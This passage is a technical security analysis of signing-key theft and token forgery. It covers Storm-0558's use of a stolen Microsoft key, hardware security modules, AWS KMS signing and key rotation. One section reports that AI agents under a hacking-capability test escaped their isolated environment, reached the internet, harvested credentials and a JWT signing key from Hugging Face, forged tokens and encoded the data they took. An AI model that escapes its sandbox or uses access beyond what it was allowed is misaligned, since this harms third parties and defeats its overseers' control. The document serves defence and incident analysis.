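In September 2023 Microsoft had published an apparent answer. It said that a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory, which contained the key. Staff had then moved the dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network. Storm-0558 had broken into that network between April and August 2021 through an engineer's account that had access to the debugging environment.

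Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It realised soon after publication that the post was wrong, told the board in November, and corrected the post on 12 March 2024. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the signing environment through operational errors and that the group had found it through the engineer's account. The evidence is circumstantial. Microsoft knows of only one other break-in by this group, in 2021, when the intruders looked for information about identity systems.

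Microsoft did not know how the group got the key, so it could not show that it had closed off that route or that the group had taken no other keys. If the key had never left the signing environment, the group could not have forged tokens on its own rented servers. The group would have had to take over Microsoft's signing service and request each signature there, where Microsoft might have noticed.

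### Seven years old and still trusted

Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. Its enterprise identity system, now called Entra ID, changed its keys automatically, but staff changed the consumer system's keys by hand, and rarely. After a manual change contributed to a large cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped changing consumer keys. It meant to automate the process but had not done so by 2023, and it had no alarm for active keys that were too old.

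Stopping key changes was an understandable reaction to the outage, because a faulty change locks customers out within minutes, while an old key causes no visible trouble until someone steals it. The board criticised Microsoft for stopping without prioritising the automated replacement.

According to the board, the 2016 key would no longer have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept changing keys manually, rotated them automatically, or had an alarm for old keys. Whether this would have stopped the group depends on how the theft happened. If the crash theory is right and Microsoft had retired the key on time in March 2021, the April crash dump would have contained its successor instead. A successor with the same five-year life would still have worked in 2023. With monthly rotation, which the board gives as an example, the stolen key would have expired long before the group began reading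 mail in May 2023. The group would then have needed continuing access to Microsoft's keys, or a second theft.

The key's age helped the investigation. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it, so after cancelling the key, Microsoft could attribute every use of it to the intruders and trace their victims. An alarm for any new token signed with that key could have exposed the group much earlier.

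### A consumer key for government mail

A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. Microsoft ran separate signing systems for consumers and organisations, but customers had asked for one address where their software could get both systems' public keys. Microsoft provided a combined list without adequately updating the libraries that checked tokens. Some applications, including mail for organisations, then accepted a valid signature from any key on the list.

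Suppose Acme uses Microsoft for its mail and a thief forges a token for Lena with the consumer key. The verifier finds the key on the list, and the signature is correct. Comparing the issuer's name in the token with the expected name doesn't help, because the thief chose that name too. The verifier has to check that the key itself belongs to the issuer responsible for Lena's account:

accept only if: signature is valid under key k, and k ∈ keys of the expected issuer

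If Microsoft's mail service had enforced the second condition, the group could not have used this key to enter the mailboxes of the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other organisation. The personal accounts would still have been exposed.

The board found that, besides mail, the key could have worked for other Microsoft applications and for other companies' software that relied on Microsoft sign-ins. Some of that software accepted consumer accounts on purpose, and some failed to check tokens properly. Microsoft concluded from its logs that the group had used the key only for mail.

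Other cloud providers had defences that could have limited the damage. Where possible, Google keeps a database of the credentials it issues and checks incoming ones against it, so a forged token fails even if its signature is valid. This check can't be done offline, and outside services without access to the database can't use it. Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair for signing requests, so a stolen key exposes only one customer. At Microsoft, a single key could sign tokens for every consumer and, because of the flaw, for organisations too.

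### Inside a hardware security module

An HSM addresses the first failure, the leak of the key. When an administrator creates a key pair, the device generates the private key with its own random-number generator and returns only the public key. To sign a token, the signing service sends the device a hash of the token's header and claims. If the service crashes, its memory may contain tokens and perhaps its HSM password, but not the private key.

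The device enforces limits that the administrator sets when creating the key. Many HSMs use a standard interface called PKCS #11, in which a well-protected signing key would have these attributes:

| Attribute | Setting | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| CKA_SENSITIVE | True | The device will not output the key unencrypted |
| CKA_EXTRACTABLE | False | The device will not output the key in encrypted form either |
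| CKA_SIGN | True | The key may make signatures |
| CKA_LOCAL | True | The device generated the key itself |
| CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE | True | Nobody has ever been able to export the key |

The device sets the last two attributes itself, and an auditor can read them. Once a key is sensitive and non-extractable, even an administrator can't reverse those settings. Making the key non-extractable matters as much as making it sensitive, because an attacker with enough rights could otherwise have the HSM encrypt it under another key that the attacker knows, then decrypt the result elsewhere.

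HSMs can also import keys made outside them, but importing a key doesn't disable existing copies. If Microsoft had moved the 2016 key into an HSM in 2022, a copy stolen in 2021 would still have worked. A company that adopts HSMs after a suspected theft needs to generate new keys in them and stop trusting the old ones.

Operators have separate roles. A security officer sets up the device and its accounts, the signing service may request signatures, and an auditor may read the logs. A thief who steals the signing service's password can therefore request signatures but can't create accounts or change how the device protects its keys.

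For the most sensitive operations, such as restoring keys to a new device, the HSM can require a quorum, for example any three of five officers. One common method splits a secret K between them with a curve:

f(x) = K + ax + bx² (mod p)

Here p is a large prime number, a and b are random, and each officer's smart card holds one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and therefore K, but two points leave every value of K equally likely, so a thief needs at least three cards. The company can lose two cards and still recover K.

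A company may need the same signing key in several HSMs, to handle the load or to survive the failure of one. The devices can make an encrypted backup that only HSMs in the same group can open, and adding a new device to the group requires the quorum. Someone with the backup file and three of the five cards could load the key into their own HSM, so companies have to guard the cards as carefully as the key and keep them in different places. A token issuer can also do without a backup, because it can replace a lost signing key and publish the new public key. Sign-ins may fail until verifiers fetch the new key.

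### What FIPS 140-3 certifies

Buyers often look for HSMs certified under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic products. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a joint US and Canadian programme reviews the results and issues the certificate. The standard has four levels. Level 1 can cover ordinary software, while Level 3 requires strong physical protection against tampering and requires each operator to sign in individually.

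A certificate applies to a particular version of the hardware and firmware, in a particular mode of operation. When the maker fixes a security flaw, the corrected firmware may have no certificate until the programme has reviewed it. A product announcement may also describe a design goal rather than a certificate. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* describes a security chip for its newest cloud servers as "engineered to meet" Level 3, and links that phrase to the official list of products still going through validation.

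Even a valid certificate covers only the device. It doesn't show that a company made its keys non-extractable, gave signing rights to the right programs or ever replaced a key. A certified HSM will sign a token for a nonexistent administrator if an authorised program sends the request. The certificate also doesn't cover the software that verifies tokens, so a certified HSM would not have stopped Exchange Online from accepting tokens signed with a consumer key for access to the State Department's mail.

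### What Microsoft changed

Between 24 June and 3 July 2023, Microsoft revoked the stolen key, cleared cached copies of it and fixed the software that checks tokens. It also replaced its other signing keys with ones created on its enterprise system, which it considered safer. In November 2023 it started the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that has published four progress reports.

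The first, Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), announced that Azure Managed HSM, Microsoft's cloud HSM service, now generated, stored and automatically rotated the keys that sign access tokens for Entra ID and consumer accounts. The change covered the public and US government clouds. It addressed the theft of the key and the neglected rotation, a little over a year after the intrusion.

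Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) reported that the company had moved its consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines as a further layer of protection, and was moving Entra's. The processor encrypts the memory of these machines, so the host computer's administrators and software can't read it.

This layer is useful because keys in HSMs don't always stay there. A large identity service signs tokens constantly, and sending each one to an HSM across a network takes time. The board accepted that ordinary HSMs may not be practical at some scales. Microsoft lists protecting keys in memory as a separate goal from storing them in HSMs, which suggests that its signing servers hold keys in memory while using them. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, a slide deck by Azure's chief technology officer (Russinovich, 2026), shows the general pattern. An HSM releases a secret to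 a protected environment after attestation, much as a KMS can release a dataset's key to an enclave.

If Microsoft's signing service works this way, protecting a key in use depends on the confidential machine as well as the HSM. A crash dump taken by the host would contain only encrypted memory. But a dump written by the operating system inside the machine could still contain the readable key, and an intruder there might also be able to read it. The security chip in Microsoft's newest servers could close this gap. Microsoft says it lets a program use a key that stays inside the chip, without the usual network delay.

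For the wrong-issuer flaw, Microsoft has been replacing its assortment of token-checking code with a standard library. The reported progress on both fronts is as follows:

| Date | Signing service | Checking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Consumer service on confidential machines, Entra ID in progress | Standard library checks 90% of Entra tokens for Microsoft's own applications |
| November 2025 | About 95% of Entra ID's signing machines are confidential | Standard library checks more than 94% of Entra tokens within Microsoft |
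| 2026 | A service called XKMS is "100% on confidential computing" | No newer figure |

The November 2025 figures come from Microsoft's progress page, and the last row comes from one of Russinovich's slides. That slide doesn't show which tokens XKMS signs, so it isn't evidence that Entra ID has finished its move. Microsoft also reports on the progress page that it checks critical tokens against stored records and has divided many kinds of keys so that each covers less.

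Microsoft is the only source for all of these figures. SecurityWeek also presented the April 2025 changes as the company's claims. The board had recommended that CISA check the major cloud providers' practices every year and publish the results.

The percentages also understate the remaining risk. If all the signing machines share a key, an attacker needs to compromise only one of the unconverted 5%. Someone forging tokens will likewise choose an application that still uses old checking code. The 94% is a share of tokens, so the remaining 6% could be spread over many small applications. It also excludes software from other companies, because Microsoft can give them a library but can't force them to use it.

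Microsoft published its fourth report in July 2026. The summary, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), says that three objectives have reached their targets, but it doesn't name them or give a new figure for signing keys. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) puts "cross-boundary credential isolation", which measures the removal of credentials that an intruder could use to cross from one environment into another, at 98.7%, up from about 94% in April 2025. The company also aims to move critical products to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029. HSMs can't protect a private key if an attacker can calculate it from the public key.

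Microsoft said its 2025 signing changes countered the routes it "suspects" Storm-0558 used. It still had not established how the group got the key.

### Forged tokens for agents

A similar theft today could affect many AI agents, though the board's account involves none. Microsoft's agent identities get their tokens from Entra ID, which also signs in a company's employees. The July 2026 summary presents Entra's managed identities as a way to authenticate and govern companies' AI agents.

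Someone who steals an authorization server's signing key can ignore the limits the server puts on an agent. Suppose Acme's scheduling agent normally gets a five-minute token to read Lena's calendar. The thief could sign a token that names the same agent but lets it change every calendar in the company for a year. The calendar API could reject tokens with such a long lifetime, but the thief could then sign a new five-minute token whenever the last one expired. It would be safer for the API to keep its own record of what each agent may do, because the thief can't change that record by signing a token.

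Key-bound tokens don't prevent forgery either, because the forger can create a key pair, put its thumbprint in the forged token and sign a valid DPoP proof for every request. The board recommends DPoP because it prevents the reuse of stolen tokens. If DPoP had been in use in 2023, investigators might also not have had to search for tokens stolen from victims' phones.

The enterprise route in MCP makes it more important for a company's identity provider to protect its signing key. A thief with that key could forge an ID-JAG for any employee and present it to the calendar vendor, along with the agent's credential for that vendor. The vendor's authorization server would then issue a genuine access token and record it as genuine. Checking the access token against the vendor's database would not reveal the forgery, because the forged item was the ID-JAG. The vendor would have to ask Acme's identity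 provider whether it had issued that ID-JAG.

Acme could look for forgeries by comparing logs. If its identity provider records the serial number of every token it issues, and Acme's APIs record those they accept, then:

suspected forgeries = serial numbers accepted − serial numbers issued

A careful thief could give a forged token the serial number of a real one, so the comparison should also cover the user, scope and time of issue. The comparison only works if both sides keep complete logs, and most of Storm-0558's victims did not have them.

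Acme could also write a rule like Big Yellow Taxi for its agents. A rule based on past activity would raise more false alarms for agents than for a mail application, because agents choose their calls as they work and their normal behaviour varies more. A fixed list of which agents may open which mailboxes would raise fewer false alarms, but it would miss a forger who impersonated a listed agent and opened only that agent's usual mailboxes.

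## The Hugging Face intrusion: forged tokens from a readable signing key

In July 2026, AI agents stole a signing key from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Unlike Microsoft, which never established how Storm-0558 got its signing key, Hugging Face could tell where the agents had found the key. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems Hugging Face uses to process datasets.

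Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline dated 27 July, reconstructs the campaign, which ran from 9 to 13 July. The intruders spent about two and a half of those days inside the company's systems. The timeline describes them as a single agent, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later put their number at about 700 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

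### Credentials within reach

Hugging Face ran its dataset software on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in containers on a group of machines called a cluster. The agents started with the credentials of one such program. According to Everywan's *136 keys in one object*, they needed no further software vulnerability to reach a large store of keys. They read other credentials or requested them from the cluster, and the systems they called accepted those credentials as valid.

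Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) follows the sequence through the timeline. These were the main credentials:

| Credential | How the agents got it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Database password with no expiry | Read it from a program's environment variables | An internal database of the dataset service |
| A machine's temporary cloud credentials | Read them from inside a container on that machine | The cluster, under the machine's identity |
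| Service-account tokens valid for 24 hours | Requested them from the cluster | The rights of a storage program, including the right to start programs anywhere in the cluster |
| Key for the company's private network | Read it from the cluster's secrets | Internal networks, on which the agents enrolled devices 181 times |
| Credential shared by several clusters | Read it from the cluster's secrets | Administrator rights on two clusters within one second, and on others that accepted it |
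| JWT signing key | Read it from the cluster's secrets | Valid identity tokens on demand |

Hugging Face stored 136 keys in one object, including the network key and the shared credential, so a single permitted read returned all of them. skybrian-links' *Tailscale didn't stop the Hugging Face intrusion* quotes Tailscale, which makes the private network software, asking why anyone could read long-lived keys at all. Tailscale suggests a vault that accepts a long-lived credential once, never returns it, and issues only short-lived credentials derived from it. A data catalogue does much the same when it issues storage credentials.

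### Tokens without an issuer

The agents used two kinds of token that they should not have had. The cluster issued the first kind, 24-hour service-account tokens, through a documented function to a caller with permission to request them. The cluster therefore set their lifetime and could have refused or logged the request.

The agents forged the other kind of token themselves. With the signing key, they could create validly signed tokens with any user, audience and expiry. According to the timeline, these tokens were short-lived, but the agents chose that lifetime and could sign another token whenever one expired. They began reading the cluster's secrets at 20:23 UTC on 11 July, and their last recorded action came nearly 42 hours later, long enough to use about 250 ten-minute tokens one after another.

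A ten-minute lifetime limits how long an attacker can use a copied token, because only the issuer can grant a new one. An attacker who has copied the signing key can forge new tokens without contacting the issuer. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that the issuer's logs therefore contain no record of the forged tokens.

Comparing the tokens that services accept with those the issuer recorded can expose a forgery, as it could have at Microsoft. Delinea, which sells identity security products, therefore goes too far in concluding that forged tokens leave nothing to detect and that replacing the key is the only remedy. Delinea itself notes that several of the stolen credentials came from networks their owners had never used. Hugging Face has since committed to tools that flag tokens from unexpected places, though a thief working inside the cluster might evade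 them.

Hugging Face saw the forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets, so access to the signing key seems to have added little to the damage. An attacker with other aims could have forged tokens in other users' names and tried them at every service that trusted the key.

### Encrypted on disk, readable on request

The signing key was in a Kubernetes Secret, the standard object for storing passwords and keys that programs in a cluster need. Kubernetes displays these values in base64, which anyone can decode, so many operators also encrypt the stored copy. Hugging Face used EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, which encrypts the disks that hold a cluster's data. Since Kubernetes version 1.28, EKS also encrypts the data by default, using a key management service (KMS).

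None of this stopped the agents, because of the way a program normally gets a Secret:

1. An engineer saves the signing key as a Secret.
2. The API server, the part of Kubernetes that handles all requests, encrypts the Secret and writes it to the cluster's database.
3. A program asks the API server for the Secret and presents its service-account token.
4. The API server checks whether that account may read the Secret. If so, it decrypts the Secret and returns the key in readable form.

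Someone who steals a disk or a backup gets only the encrypted copy from step 2. But the agents read the key at step 3 through accounts with read permission, so the API server decrypted it for them as it would for any authorised reader.

The encrypted complaints table in the enclave example also relied on a KMS, but that KMS required proof of which software was making the request before it released the data key. In a cluster, the API server sends requests to the KMS on behalf of anyone with the right permission. A stronger cipher or a customer-owned encryption key would not change that permission check.

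Other projects have kept signing keys in similar places. AIStore, NVIDIA's storage software, used to sign tokens with an HMAC, so every service that checked a token needed the same secret that signed it. NVIDIA's *Eliminating Cluster Authentication Risks* (2026) explains that copies of this secret could end up in files, Kubernetes Secrets, program definitions and environment variables. AIStore now supports a key pair, so only its authentication service needs the private key. This leaves far fewer copies to steal, but an intruder who can read the private key can still forge tokens.

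Operators who can't yet move the signing key to an HSM or a KMS can still monitor access to it. trackr.live recommends running the issuer on dedicated machines and raising an alert whenever anyone reads the Kubernetes Secret that holds the key. This alert can miss some reads, because Kubernetes also places a copy of the Secret inside the program that uses it. Someone with full control of the machine can read that copy without going through the API server, and the agents had gained such control of eleven machines. An HSM or a KMS that signs on request would have left no readable copy of the key on any of them.

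### What an audience limit contains

An audience limit confines a stolen token to one service, but a thief with the signing key can forge tokens for any audience. The thief can write "calendar" in one token and "tickets" in the next, and the audience in each matches the value that API checks for.

The agents' 24-hour tokens are an intermediate case. Anyone with permission to request a Kubernetes service-account token can name the audience they want. Since version 1.33, Kubernetes has by default restricted each machine to audiences that programs on it already use. According to trackr.live, this probably would not have stopped the agents, because nearly every program in a cluster has a token for the API server, which was the audience the agents needed.

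| What the thief has | What an audience limit does |
|---|---|
| A token | Confines the thief to one service |
| Permission to request tokens | Helps if the issuer restricts which audiences the caller may name |
| The signing key | Nothing, because the thief writes the audience |

Separate signing keys limit the damage from the theft of one key, provided each service trusts only the key meant for it. Jupyter K8s' *Key Rotation* describes this arrangement in software for running notebooks (interactive documents with code) on Kubernetes. Two components issue tokens, and each trusts only the tokens it signed itself. Their keys are in separate Kubernetes Secrets, but an intruder with administrator rights over the cluster could read both. To prevent this, at least one key has to be kept where the cluster's administrators can't reach it.

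### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face's monitoring systems detected signs of the agents, and an AI-based tool combined these signals and recognized an attack. But it gave the alert too low a priority and did not page the on-call engineer. The agents made their main advance into the clusters on Saturday, 11 July. Once the security team became involved, it found and closed the agents' way in and cut off their network access.

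Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that a serious signal would now page someone within minutes on any day of the week. That would shorten a campaign that lasts days, but it would have been too slow for the shared credential, which gave the agents administrator rights on two clusters within a second. Only an automatic response could have come close to reacting in time.

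The company revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected and began replacing others as a precaution. Its first automated search of the captured traffic found only about a quarter of the secrets it eventually recovered, because the agents had encoded much of what they took. Replacing only the credentials found in that first search would have left many stolen ones working.

According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), Hugging Face then replaced its network keys, cloud keys, database credentials and JWT signing keys, even on clusters the agents had never entered. It also rebuilt a core cluster from scratch, gave each cluster its own connector credential and moved more programs to workload identity. Delinea gives a persuasive reason for replacing so much: when many systems share long-lived credentials, the owner can't prove where a thief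 didn't use them.

Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens too. It had already cancelled the stolen credentials when OpenAI got in touch on 20 July to request this (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

### When a replaced key stops working

After a company replaces a stolen signing key, each verifier keeps accepting forged tokens until it fetches the updated key set.

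Suppose Acme discovers that someone has copied its authorization server's signing key. At 14:00 it publishes a new key and removes the old one. Three services check Acme's tokens, and in the worst case each fetched the key set just before 14:00.

| Service | Refreshes its key set every | Accepts forged tokens until, at the latest | Average further exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket API | 5 minutes | 14:05 | 2.5 minutes |
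| Calendar API | 1 hour | 15:00 | 30 minutes |
| Document archive | 24 hours | 14:00 the next day | 12 hours |

latest use of a forged token = time the public key is removed + refresh interval

Acme's own tokens last five minutes at all three services, and that makes no difference. At the archive, the thief could sign 288 five-minute tokens in a row or one that lasts all day. A forged token with an expiry a year away would also fail at 14:00 the next day, because the archive would no longer have a key to check it with. (This assumes that the archive checks the token on every request. If it checks once and then opens a session of its own, Acme has to end the session as well.)

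trackr.live says short lifetimes can end the exposure earlier. That is true of any single forged token, but someone who still holds the key can replace it with another. Lifetimes would matter again if the key had been in an HSM and the intruder had only been able to request signatures. Once Acme withdrew that permission, the intruder would be left with tokens that were running out.

Many services also fetch the key set when they receive a token with a key identifier they don't recognise. This helps if Acme adds the new key and removes the old one in the same step, because the first genuine token with the new identifier makes the service drop the stolen key. The routine procedure of keeping both keys published for a while would be harmful here. If Acme left the old key in place until 15:00, the archive might receive a new token at 14:01, fetch both keys and trust the stolen one until 14:01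 the next day.

Automatic rotation can have the same effect. Jupyter K8s adds a new key to its Secret on a schedule and keeps old ones, up to three by default, so that users aren't interrupted. If an operator responded to a theft only by triggering the next scheduled rotation, the software would still accept the stolen key.

A stale key set can also make a service refuse genuine tokens. On 8 January 2026, some customers of Logto, a sign-in provider, couldn't sign in for about an hour because Logto had changed its signing key while a cache on its own domain still held an old key set. Logto's *Postmortem* (2026) says the company cleared the cache and went back to the previous key. After a theft, going back to the previous key would also restore the thief's access, so Acme would have to accept failed sign-ins until its caches had the new key set.

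Caches between the issuer and the services add to the delay. If Acme's web servers can serve an old key set for an hour, the archive could trust the stolen key for 25 hours. Acme can shorten the delay by clearing its caches and restarting its own services, but it has to ask other companies to do the same with theirs.

A shorter refresh interval adds little load, since a service that fetches the key set every five minutes makes 288 small requests a day. It does make the service depend more on the issuer. The operator has to decide whether the service should keep the old copy when a fetch fails, which prolongs trust in a stolen key, or discard it, which locks everyone out.

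Some issuers will also check a token on request. HashiCorp's *Identity tokens* describes both methods for Vault, the company's product for storing secrets. A service can check a token against a published key set or send it to Vault for checking. A service that sent every token to Vault could learn of a cancelled key at once, but would lose the benefits of offline checking. For services that check tokens offline, trackr.live advises companies to write down each service's refresh interval before they need it, and says that few probably have.

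### What the agents reached, and what stopped them

The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with solutions to the security challenges in OpenAI's test. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces the company's statement that the only customer records the agents read were operational metadata about search queries. The agents read the internal database behind the dataset service but did not change it, and network records showed no bulk copying. They also gained write access to a few internal code repositories and proposed a change there, but none of their changes took effect.

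These findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* noted that independent forensic confirmation was still missing. But Hugging Face's timeline discloses many of the company's mistakes, which makes it more credible than a bare assurance.

Several controls held even though the agents had valid credentials. The machines they had taken over lacked permission to change cloud resources, so Amazon refused every such request. The agents had marked the destructive requests as dry runs, which test whether a caller has permission without carrying out the action, so these requests don't show that the agents meant to destroy anything. Hugging Face's systems also denied 84 operations against its credential store and cluster keys. The main production database accepted connections only over a private link from listed addresses,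 and the agents never reached it. They also tried to use their repository access to reach the company's build system, but rules about what that system may run blocked them.

All of these controls worked without anyone noticing the intrusion, and they limited what a credential could do after a system had accepted it as genuine. The shared connector credential had no comparable limit, because Hugging Face had given it full administrator rights on every cluster that used it.

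## AWS KMS: signing tokens with a key that cannot be copied

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could read its signing key because the cluster stored the key as data. AWS Key Management Service (KMS) creates signing keys inside hardware security modules (HSMs) and has no function that returns them. The issuer instead sends KMS the contents of each token, or a hash of the contents, and KMS returns a signature.

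### From a new key to a signed token

Suppose Acme runs its own authorization server on AWS and wants to give Lena's scheduling agent a five-minute token for an internal calendar API. An administrator prepares the key once:

1. Call CreateKey with a key type, such as ECC_NIST_P384, and the usage SIGN_VERIFY.
2. In the key's policy, give the permission kms:Sign to the authorization server's role and to no other.
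3. Call GetPublicKey, rewrite the result as a JSON Web Key with an identifier such as "2026-12", and add it to Acme's published key set.

For each token, the authorization server then does the following:

1. Write the header and claims, encode each in base64url and join them with a full stop.
2. Hash the resulting text and send the hash to KMS.
3. Convert the signature that KMS returns, encode it and append it after a second full stop.
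4. Log the token's serial number, subject, audience, scope and expiry.

The request to KMS has four important fields:

```
KeyId:            1234abcd-12ab-34cd-56ef-1234567890ab
Message:          SHA-384( header + "." + claims )
MessageType:      DIGEST
SigningAlgorithm: ECDSA_SHA_384
```

The conversion in step 3 is easy to miss. According to AWS's *Sign*, KMS returns this kind of signature in DER format, which JWTs don't use. The signature consists of two numbers. DER gives each a length marker and drops leading zeros, while a JWT here needs each number as a full 48 bytes. If Acme skips the conversion, verifiers reject every token, so someone notices at once. If its code converts the numbers but doesn't restore the zeros, about one token in 128 fails, and the fault takes much longer to find.

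The MessageType parameter indicates whether Acme has already hashed the message. If Acme sends a hash but sets MessageType to RAW, KMS hashes it again and ordinary verifiers reject the signature. AWS warns that labelling unhashed data as a digest can compromise security.

The key type determines which algorithms are available, and AWS's *keySpec* says nobody can change it after creation. These are the main choices for JWTs:

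| JWT algorithm | KMS key type | KMS signing algorithm | Signature size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS256 | RSA_2048, 3072 or 4096 | RSASSA_PKCS1_V1_5_SHA_256 | 256 bytes with a 2,048-bit key |
| PS256 | RSA_2048, 3072 or 4096 | RSASSA_PSS_SHA_256 | 256 bytes with a 2,048-bit key |
| ES256 | ECC_NIST_P256 | ECDSA_SHA_256 | 64 bytes |
| ES384 | ECC_NIST_P384 | ECDSA_SHA_384 | 96 bytes |
| EdDSA | ECC_NIST_EDWARDS25519 | ED25519_SHA_512 | 64 bytes |

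For RSA keys, AWS prefers PSS and keeps the older PKCS #1 v1.5 method for compatibility. Here that matters because Bertocci's standard requires every service that follows it to support RS256, which uses the older method. The last three rows use elliptic curves, which give much shorter signatures than RSA.

AWS (2025) added Ed25519, the algorithm in the last row, in November 2025. JWTs use the plain version of the two in KMS. It accepts only RAW messages, so the issuer has to send the whole header and claims instead of a hash. KMS accepts messages of up to 4,096 bytes. Since base64url turns every three bytes into four characters, the header and claims can't exceed 3,071 bytes before encoding. Lena's are a few hundred bytes. A token whose authorization details name a hundred repositories might not fit, and Acme would have to sign that one with an algorithm that accepts a hash.

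Acme also needs two logs. AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, can record each call to KMS, but when Acme sends only a hash, KMS can't tell whom the token is for or what it permits. The authorization server's own log supplies those details. Together the two logs reveal signatures that the server didn't account for:

unexplained signatures = Sign calls in CloudTrail − tokens in the issuer's log

A few will be harmless, for example when the server repeats a request after a timeout. A sudden jump suggests that someone else is using the key.

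### Changing the key

Even a key that nobody can copy needs replacing from time to time. An intruder may have used it unnoticed, or someone may find a faster way to calculate private keys from public ones. Regular replacement also gives Acme practice for when it has to replace a key quickly.

AWS recommends automatic rotation wherever possible, but KMS offers it only for symmetric encryption keys that it generated. It doesn't automatically rotate asymmetric keys, HMAC keys, imported keys or keys in a customer's own HSM cluster. With a symmetric key, KMS can add new key material behind the same identifier and keep the old material for decrypting old data, so programs that use the key don't need to change. A new signing key has a new public key, and KMS has no record of which systems need a copy. Acme therefore has to create a second KMS key and manage the switch itself.

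Suppose verifiers keep the published key set for up to an hour, tokens last 15 minutes, and verifiers allow five minutes for clocks that disagree. A routine change that starts at 09:00 looks like this:

| Time | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Publish the new public key beside the old one | Some verifiers won't fetch it until 10:00 |
| 10:00 | Start signing with the new key | Every verifier now has it |
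| 10:20 | Withdraw the old public key and disable the old KMS key | The last old token expired at 10:15, plus five minutes' leeway |
| 11:20 | The change is complete | The last verifier has dropped the old public key |

earliest switch = publication + cache time

earliest withdrawal = switch + token lifetime + clock leeway

If Acme started signing with the new key at 09:01, some verifiers would reject genuine tokens for up to 59 minutes, as happened to Logto's customers. If Acme withdrew the old key at 10:01, it would break tokens that had 14 minutes left. Between 10:00 and 10:20, Acme can go back to the old key if something fails. After a theft, Acme would skip these waits.

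Giving the authorization server the exact key ID is safer than switching keys through a KMS alias, a name that an administrator can point at a different key. The server writes the key identifier into the token's header before it requests the signature. If someone repoints the alias in between, the header names one key and KMS signs with another. KMS changes also take time to spread through the service, so requests made at the same moment could use different keys. As a check, the server can compare the exact key ID with the one KMS returns with each signature.

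### Ten million tokens a day

AWS charges $1 a month for a key and $0.15 for every 10,000 signatures with an elliptic-curve key. Signing ten million tokens a day therefore costs $150 a day, or about $4,500 a month. A 2,048-bit RSA key is cheaper. In AWS's Chinese price list, requests using these keys cost a fifth as much as requests using other asymmetric keys. At that ratio, the daily cost would be $30.

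Ten million tokens a day means an average of 116 signatures a second. AWS's *Request quotas* lists a default limit of 1,000 requests a second for all of an account's elliptic-curve keys in one region. RSA keys and the post-quantum ML-DSA keys have separate limits of the same size. (One example on that page still uses the old limits of 500 and 300, which AWS (2024) raised to 1,000.) Acme can ask AWS for a higher limit.

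Requests to verify a signature count towards the same limit. Acme's services should therefore check tokens with the published key, which costs nothing and needs no call to KMS.

Shorter tokens need more signatures. An agent that works around the clock with one API uses 288 five-minute tokens a day, so ten million tokens serve about 34,700 such agents. For the same agents, other lifetimes would cost:

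| Token lifetime | Tokens a day | Signatures a second | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50 million | 579 | $750 |
| 5 minutes | 10 million | 116 | $150 |
| 15 minutes | 3.3 million | 39 | $50 |
| 1 hour | 833,000 | 10 | $12.50 |

These averages don't include the spike in requests after an outage. If the authorization server is down for ten minutes, every agent's token expires and all 34,700 agents request a new one when it returns. At 1,000 signatures a second, the last agent waits about 35 seconds. If the agents all retried every second, they would add to the queue, so they should wait a random and increasing time between attempts.

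### A short-lived key in memory

An issuer with much more traffic can use two levels of keys. Each signing server creates a temporary key pair in its own memory, and a long-lived key in hardware signs a certificate for the temporary public key. The server then signs tokens itself, without a network call. If ten servers each renew their key every hour, they need 240 hardware signatures a day instead of ten million. At KMS prices, 240 signatures cost less than a cent.

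SPIRE, the software that gives programs their SPIFFE identities, can work this way. Its server creates a signing key and gets a certificate for it from a higher authority, whose root key can be in an HSM. The server's certificate lasts a day by default, and the certificates the server issues to programs last an hour. A program presents the server's certificate along with its own, so a verifier that has only the root certificate can check the whole chain.

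For JWTs, SPIRE instead publishes a list of public keys, which verifiers trust without checking a certificate. An OAuth issuer faces the same choice. It can put the certificate in every token, but many verifiers ignore that field, or it can publish each temporary key in its key set, which ordinary verifiers understand. If it publishes the temporary keys, the hardware key no longer protects the tokens by itself, because anyone who can add a key to the set can make valid tokens without the hardware key.

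This faster method lets someone who takes over a signing server copy the temporary key and forge tokens elsewhere. KMS logs no longer help, because individual tokens never pass through KMS. Suppose Acme publishes an hourly key at 09:00, uses it from 10:00 to 11:00 and withdraws it at 11:20. If verifiers cache keys for an hour, the last one drops the key at 12:20. A copy stolen at 09:00 would work for three hours and 20 minutes, and an intruder who stayed on the server could copy the next key too.

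SPIRE can also keep its own signing keys in AWS KMS, which makes signing slower but leaves no copy of the keys in memory. KMS can sign Acme's ten million tokens a day within its default limit, so Acme has little reason to accept the extra risk of keeping a key in memory. The two-level design makes sense for an issuer that signs thousands of tokens a second or has to keep working when it can't reach KMS.

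### Signing without seeing the key

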